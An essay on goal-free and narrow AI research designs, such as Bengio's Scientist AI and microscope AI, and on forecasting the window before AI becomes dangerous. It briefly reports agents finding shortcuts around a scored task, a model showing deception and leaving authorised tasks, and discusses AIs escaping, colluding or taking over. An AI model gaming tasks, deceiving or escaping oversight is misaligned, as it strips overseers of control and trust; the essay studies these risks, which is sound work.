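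### Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to keep an AI scientist's broad knowledge but remove its goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI could escape human control only if it had intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only estimate probabilities.

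It has two parts. A world model proposes theories about causes and effects, and gives each one a weight:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

Here T is a theory and D is the data. A theory gains weight if it makes the data likely, and shorter theories start with more weight. Making a theory ten bits longer cuts its starting weight by a factor of 1,024. The second part, an inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories:

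P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose the question X is whether a drug works, and Y is the answer "yes". One theory has a weight of 0.8 and gives the drug a 90% chance of working. A second theory has a weight of 0.2 and gives it a 10% chance. The machine's answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. In practice there would be far too many theories to list, so neural networks would approximate both steps.

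The preference for short theories could encourage new concepts, since a good concept shortens many explanations at once. Cao and Yang use a similar test to judge whether a concept is worth keeping. But Zahavy's objection still applies, because curved space made the theory of gravity more complicated before it made anything simpler. A Scientist AI would also have to find general relativity before it could give the theory any weight.

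#### Predicting without trying to influence

A system that learns from human writing might copy the goals it finds there. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a more formal account of the design, therefore proposes recording most training text as facts about who said what. The system would take it as true that a certain author wrote X, and estimate separately whether X is true. It would then treat a lie as an event to explain and have no reason to imitate it.

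Even an accurate predictor could be dangerous if training rewarded it for making its predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil on purpose. To prevent this, the developers would train the system on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its answers.

The system would also check whether an answer was safe to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The system puts the chance at 55%, but estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to serious harm, so it gives no answer.

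The 2026 paper also offers a mathematical bound on the risk:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The paper groups all possible predictors by how well they score in training, and defines R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a billion.

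These numbers are only an illustration. The paper argues that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C for a working system. The bound also does not cover people misusing honest predictions, or dangers that the data does not reveal.

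#### Is choosing an experiment already an action?

A scientist who only answered questions would never collect new evidence, so in the 2025 design the AI suggests experiments and people carry them out. It favours experiments with a high information gain, which is the uncertainty about the theories before the experiment minus the uncertainty expected afterwards. For two equally likely theories, the gain is zero if they predict the same result and one bit, the maximum possible, if they predict opposite results with certainty.

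One objection is that choosing an experiment is already acting on the world, and that information gain is a goal. Bengio and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting for example that a system seeking information might propose tampering with the source of its data. They would exclude such experiments, ask the AI to reason as if its own computations had no effect on the world, and have another copy of the AI reject anything dangerous.

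These precautions seem reasonable for choosing one experiment at a time, but they are harder to apply to a whole research programme. Building a telescope tells astronomers nothing about the stars until they use it, so an AI that judged each step by its immediate information gain would have little reason to suggest building one. An AI that judged whole programmes might suggest it, but would also have to plan for delays, budgets and people. Such planning is close to the pursuit of outcomes that Barnett and Gillen consider unavoidable in large projects.

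The 2026 paper proposes putting any planning in separate code that people can inspect, and letting the predictor block dangerous actions. This is safer than hiding the planning inside a neural network, but it only moves agency to another part of the system. The 2026 paper's safety argument covers the predictor, not an agent built around it. As the 2025 paper concedes, someone could build such an agent by repeatedly asking a predictor what an agent would do next and then doing it.

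#### Progress at LawZero

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system will first serve as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action could cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

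LawZero expects the Scientist AI to contribute to scientific breakthroughs as well. So far, LawZero has published the theory and some experiments on existing language models, including one in which the models detected artificial disturbances to their own internal activity. We therefore can't yet tell how much the design reduces scientific ability. Using the Scientist AI as a guardrail will test whether its predictions are reliable, but not whether it can come up with a new theory.

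### Studying a network instead of asking it for advice

In microscope AI, another plan that Hubinger describes, people train a network to predict some data, use transparency tools to study what it has learned, and then make decisions themselves instead of asking an AI what to do. The plan restricts how people use the network, so the network itself can be very capable.

Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried something similar with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any person. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to another network through examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

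They then gave four grandmasters chess puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. The study is small, and the grandmasters may have improved partly by getting used to AlphaZero's style. Still, it is good evidence that a very narrow system can contain ideas that experts lack but can learn.

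The experiment is a better test of microscope AI than the orbit study because the researchers did not know in advance which ideas they would find, while the physicists already knew to look for Newton's force. But the grandmasters learned mainly from examples, and the new ideas did not reorganise people's understanding of chess. The rules also determined the result of each game exactly, so AlphaZero's preferred moves were a reliable guide to what was worth learning.

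AlphaZero plans how to win, which breaks one of the rules of microscope AI. Hubinger wants the network to predict without optimising for anything, but is unsure whether prediction and optimisation can be separated. To predict the best action for someone in a given situation, a network may have to search for that action itself. If that search became a plan to deceive people before interpretability tools detected it, studying the network would no longer be safe.

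The method is also slow, because people have to understand each idea before they can use it. It would therefore be better for a few important decisions than for thousands of small ones. The slowness matters less for conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and which people have to understand anyway before they can build on them.

### Dividing research among separate services

Eric Drexler argued in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that superhuman research does not require a single superhuman agent. Developers could combine many AI services, each doing a limited job and then stopping. One might propose drug molecules, another predict their side effects, and a third look for flaws in the plan to test them. People would set the aims and choose between the results.

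Protein designers already work in roughly this way when they use a chain of specialised programs. The arrangement can fail because whoever or whatever connects the programs can see and direct the whole project. Connecting them is slow and tedious, so there is a strong incentive to automate it, as Anthropic did with Claude. Bengio and colleagues add that narrow AIs might collude with each other.

Some ideas may also be missed because no service is responsible for finding them. When AI-Newton discarded one of its two kinds of mass as a duplicate, each part of the program worked correctly, but none was designed to investigate why the two were equal.

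### An assistant that only does alignment research

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building an AI just good and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, whose results would help people align a more capable successor. The assistant could know about almost anything, including people, which makes it nearly the opposite of a STEM AI. Its job and actions would be restricted instead, since it would not need access to the open internet or control over anything physical.

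Leike expected such an assistant to be useful without being smarter than the best human experts. It could propose a million ideas, and people would only have to recognise the best ones, which is often easier than inventing them. If people can't recognise a good idea even with help from AI, they can't rely on ideas from human researchers either.

That reply is fair for honest mistakes. But a human researcher rarely produces a million proposals, and searching through so many will turn up some that look convincing and are wrong. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents found shortcuts around the alignment problem they were given, even with a numerical score to check their work.

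Leike also acknowledged that much of the daily work in alignment resembles ordinary machine learning. Anyone with access to the assistant could therefore use it to make AI more powerful instead of safer. The assistant may or may not finish enough alignment research before such use becomes dangerous.

### Which restrictions have produced new concepts?

The table compares the designs by the four kinds of narrowness from the first section.

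| Design | Training data | Task | Actions | Pursuit of outcomes | New concept so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM AI | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted if the checks work | No, nobody has built a full version |
| Data filtering | Restricted | Open | Open | Open | None reported |
| Unlearning and pruning | Open, but developers remove some of what the model learned | Sometimes restricted | Open | Open | None reported |
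| Scientist AI | Open, but labelled by source | Open | Only estimates probabilities | Restricted | No, still in development |
| Microscope AI | Open | Prediction | None, people study the network | Restricted | Small ones in chess, from a system that broke the rule against planning |
| Drexler's services | Varies | Restricted | Restricted | Limited to short jobs | Path identity, if Melvin counts as a service |
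| Leike's assistant | Open | Restricted | Restricted | Not necessarily restricted | Better methods, but no new concept |

Melvin, the program that designed quantum experiments, fits Drexler's description fairly well because it did one limited job and left the interpretation to physicists. Melvin and AlphaZero were both extremely narrow in their data and task, but they had a fast and accurate way to test possibilities, which many fields lack.

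The designs that keep a model's broad knowledge might work in more of those fields, but they have less of a track record. A useful test would be to give a filtered or goal-free model a formerly open problem that an unrestricted model has solved. The restricted model's training data would have to leave out the solution, and people would have to give both models the same amount of help.

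## How long the window might last

An AI research assistant crosses the usefulness threshold when it can greatly speed up important research, and the danger threshold when it could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards in place. The window is the time between the two. Leike's plan for an alignment assistant works only if people can finish enough alignment research in that time.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes a similar idea as a "sweet spot", where the leading AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get them to use that ability, but not yet able to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have taken. The window lasts as long as AI development stays in this sweet spot.

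Carlsmith also considers using AIs outside alignment research, to secure computer systems against other AIs, forecast risks, or help governments check that rivals are keeping to an agreement. Each use may have its own sweet spot, since an AI might be good at assisting negotiators long before it could contribute to alignment.

He wants to use AI this way because AI companies will certainly use it to build more capable AI. He expects safety research that relies on human labour to fall behind quickly unless people hold AI development back. But he is not sure that a sweet spot exists, and doubts that it would last long.

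### Could an AI solve alignment without being able to rebel?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to become very useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he argues that AIs will improve at research gradually. They will make small contributions by proposing ideas, noticing problems and suggesting changes long before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. People should be able to use the results, because in almost every field it is much easier to check an idea than to come up with one.

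This claim is only about which threshold comes first, so the window could still be short. In the same essay, Christiano expects little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones, and thinks the world could go from being noticeably affected by AI to being unrecognisable in years or even months.

Yudkowsky doubts that AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous. To work out how to align a much smarter AI, a system would have to understand how minds acquire goals, how an AI might deceive the people supervising it, and which safeguards would fail. On this view, a system that understood all this could also defeat its own safeguards and rebel. Scientific ability in general may bring dangerous ability with it for much the same reasons. Carlsmith reports that the leaders of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, roughly believe that humans can't make enough progress on alignment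 either unless their intelligence is enhanced. These leaders would want a long global pause while scientists find ways to do that.

The best reply is that an AI might know exactly how a safeguard fails and still lack the computers, money or unmonitored time to rebel. Carlsmith's definition depends on the options open to an AI, so countermeasures can keep a knowledgeable AI in the sweet spot. How long they can do so is uncertain, because a more capable AI will find options that its supervisors missed.

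Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to take control would be able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Some critics think taking control could be the easier task. Many dictators have seized countries without any talent for science, and an AI might take control through speed, ruthlessness and many copies of itself. Safety restrictions would also slow down AIs doing research for people, but an AI trying to take control would ignore them. If these critics are right, AI would reach the danger threshold before it could match the best experts at alignment research, so there would be no window.

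#### Research that is hard to check

Much alignment research is empirical, which makes it easier to delegate. For example, researchers can train a model to hide a goal and then see whether a new detection method finds it. Carlsmith contrasts this with conceptual research, meaning work that experiments and formal proofs can do little to check. One example would be an argument that a safety plan will still work on AIs far smarter than any yet built. This definition would exclude general relativity, although it was a conceptual breakthrough, because astronomers could test its predictions.

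He is therefore more optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, which resembles biology or computer science. He hopes this research will be enough to produce AIs that people can trust with the conceptual part.

Recent tests support the idea that AI will not become useful for both kinds of work at the same time. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is close to what conceptual alignment research requires.

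Even when an AI's claims are easy to check, it can leave something out. A researcher can usually confirm a flaw that the AI points out in a safety plan, but if the AI reports no flaws, the researcher can't confirm that without searching for them. Empirical work has this problem too, because an experiment can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing.

### A formula for the window

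Suppose we measure an AI's capability by the length of task it can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles at a steady rate, then

window = doubling time × log₂(danger level / usefulness level).

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two levels. Suppose, for example, that an AI becomes very useful when it can complete 40-hour tasks (one working week) and dangerous when it can complete 2,000-hour tasks (about one working year). The danger level is 50 times the usefulness level, and log₂(50) is about 5.6. If the task length doubles every seven months, the window lasts about 40 months. If it doubles every four months, the window lasts about 23 months.

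Nobody knows the true thresholds, but the window's length depends on them logarithmically, so even a large error in them changes it fairly little. If the danger level were 4,000 hours instead of 2,000, the window would be only one doubling time longer.

The formula also works for different kinds of research. If an AI had to reach 400 hours before it was much help with conceptual alignment work, only 2.3 doublings would remain before the danger level, or about nine months at the faster rate.

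### How quickly task lengths are growing

METR publishes the best-known measurements of this kind. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to complete a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each AI, it then fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

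A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AIs are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the time an AI spends working alone. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

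METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and revised the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that horizons had recently been growing tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing power and could no longer expand so quickly.

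| Rate of growth | Doubling time | Window from 40 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate | 7 months | 40 months |
| METR's January 2026 estimate, for models since 2023 | 4.3 months (131 days) | 24 months |
| Tenfold growth a year | 3.6 months | 20 months |

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. If time horizons double every 131 days, the best models would have reached 40 hours that autumn and would reach 2,000 hours in autumn 2028. On these assumptions, the window has already opened.

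Both thresholds are well above 16 hours, the limit of what METR could then measure reliably. The November update added much longer tasks, but timing a person on a year-long task is very expensive.

Extrapolating also assumes that each doubling is equally hard, which isn't true even within METR's data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between length and difficulty was steadier outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, but there could be another easy or difficult stretch between a week and a year.

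The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the difference between one person and another, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The window would then open and close about five months earlier or later, but its length would hardly change.

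#### Real work is messier

METR's main tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from such benchmarks with data on how AIs perform inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models in September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

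The figures look better at lower reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. If their horizon on real research is therefore about three hours, they are still 3.7 doublings short of a working week. Even at METR's fast rate, the window would not open until early 2028, and slower growth would delay and lengthen it.

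This is the best evidence against a short window, though it has some problems. Naam responds to the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The second objection could matter a great deal, because no AI could reach 80% if more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible.

An AI also may not need 80% reliability to be useful. A research assistant that fails half the time can still help if people or a proof checker can reject the failures. An AI trying to escape from its developers would need to be more reliable, because it might get only one attempt before they noticed and shut it down. This lengthens the window between AI being useful for research and being able to rebel. It doesn't much lengthen the window before AI can be misused, since a criminal can run a cheap model thousands of times and keep whatever works.

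### What happens if AI speeds up AI research

The formula assumes a steady pace of progress, but AI already does much of the work at the leading laboratories. METR examined whether this had sped up progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

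Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The public part relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of what caused the speedup.

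If task lengths also began to grow twice as fast, the 24-month window would shrink to 12. It would shrink further if the acceleration continued. Suppose the first doubling takes d months, and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. Then n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

With d = 4.3 and r = 0.8, the 5.6 doublings take about 15 months instead of 24. Under these assumptions, an unlimited number of doublings would take only 21.5 months, so raising the danger threshold from 2,000 hours to 8,000 adds only about two months, compared with nearly nine at a steady pace. In practice, shortages of chips and electricity, or experiments that take a fixed amount of time, would slow the process at some point.

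A shorter window can allow just as much safety research if AI speeds that research up enough. Christiano argues that AI speeds up work on alignment as well as on capabilities, and OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher. If the window shrinks from 24 months to 12, alignment research has to go twice as fast for the same amount to get done. At 1.3 times the speed, people would get less than 16 months' worth.

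Alignment will probably benefit less. A company can tell whether a new training method makes its models more capable by running benchmarks or, eventually, from its revenue, and it can try again if the method fails. Assessing whether a very capable AI is aligned depends more on human judgment, and the company might not get a second chance after a serious mistake. Legislation and treaties also still take about as long as before.

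### Moving the danger threshold

Countermeasures lengthen the window by raising the capability an AI needs to cause a catastrophe. Examples include restricting an AI's internet access, having another AI monitor it, and making it harder for an AI to copy itself to outside computers. AI can help build these defences during the window, which can extend it further.

The threshold can also fall. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

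Misuse may have a much lower threshold than rebellion, because the person supplies the motive and much of the planning. If AIs could help someone cause a catastrophe at 20 hours but did not speed up research greatly until 40, the formula would give

4.3 × log₂(20/40) = −4.3 months.

A negative window means the danger arrives before the main benefit. Carlsmith's definition does not cover this case, since it concerns only whether AIs could disempower humanity themselves. So AIs could be in his sweet spot and still be too dangerous to release to the public. Companies could then give the full version only to trusted researchers, as some of the data-filtering proposals suggest.

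That works only while nobody else offers something equally capable. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and remove its safeguards. The best of these models are only months behind the leading ones. If they trail by six months, for example, a company that stopped just short of the danger threshold would gain at most six months before an open model reached the same point, unless the developers of open models stopped too.

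### Forecasts that proved too slow

People planning to use the window need to know roughly when it will open and close, and recent forecasts have been poor. A week before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the forecast on the site Metaculus was for a solution around 2035. According to Mowshowitz, it had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a solution somewhat sooner, but Mowshowitz doubts that they expected one anywhere near 2026. Claude gave a 0.05% chance that a proof would arrive within 40 days, at a time when the proof may already have existed.

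Specialists in AI progress have also been surprised. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon of any model was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at 12 hours, though with very wide uncertainty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative.

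The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI forecasts, had a similar experience with METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI.

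These misses suggest allowing for a shorter window. But they don't show that every forecast is too slow, since Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google fell well below the predictions.

Yudkowsky considers the Riemann proof itself a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that for thirty years people had named solving this problem as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He thinks the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes building better AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade, although the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

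The first part of this argument is strong. Earlier results could have come from problems that happened to suit AI, but people chose the Riemann hypothesis as a test long before anyone knew how AI would do on it. The uranium comparison is less certain because enrichment is a single process that continues in the same direction, whereas an AI that can prove theorems may still be bad at work that nobody can test. The METR results on judgment suggest this is true of current AI.

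But that gap offers little reassurance that the window will last. If AI improves fastest at tasks people can test, it may become excellent at building more capable AI while still being little help with conceptual alignment research.

The proof also shows that a single measure of capability leaves out a lot. Nobody knows how many hours a person would need to prove the Riemann hypothesis, since no one had managed it in more than 160 years. The same general models complete some mathematical projects that are beyond any human expert, but fail at office tasks that take a person an afternoon. How dangerous such an AI is depends on whether a takeover would be more like those mathematical projects or those office tasks.

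### Ways to make the window longer

Companies sometimes choose to give up a product for safety. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision had only a small effect on the overall pace, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Cancelling a release also does not by itself stop a company from using the model for its own research, where acceleration begins.

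In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call.

Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. Leading laboratories would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and the government could block risky training. Laboratories would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

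The wait would matter most if AI research were accelerating rapidly. In the example above, where each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, 5.6 doublings took 15 months. If every doubling produced a model strong enough to require a wait, five waits would add 10 to 15 months, lengthening the window to 25 to 30 months. More importantly, the time between models could no longer shrink towards zero. The window would probably lengthen by less than this, because people and older models could keep working during the wait, and a law might not require a wait after every doubling.

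David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December. Established companies often support regulations that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. This is a reasonable concern about compulsory assessments and testing, but it is less persuasive about the waiting period, which would most hold back whichever company had the strongest model. Whether waiting would reduce the danger is a separate question, since a rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still make people safer.

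Lifland and colleagues go further and want an industry-wide pause or substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. They say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one and perhaps the model itself. A slowdown by only a few American companies would not prevent such theft.

People also disagree about when to slow down. If the public will tolerate only a limited pause, Carlsmith sees a good case for saving it for the sweet spot, when AI can do a great deal of safety research during the extra time. Pausing earlier would leave most of that work to people, and pausing later would mean working with AIs that might already be able to take over. But he doubts that the amount of slowing down people will accept is fixed. An early slowdown could give governments practice at coordinating and time to set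 up inspections, which would make a later one easier. He also thinks people are right to be suspicious of a company that moves quickly towards the danger threshold while promising to slow down at the last moment. If forecasts are as poor as those for the Riemann hypothesis, the company might not know when that moment had come.
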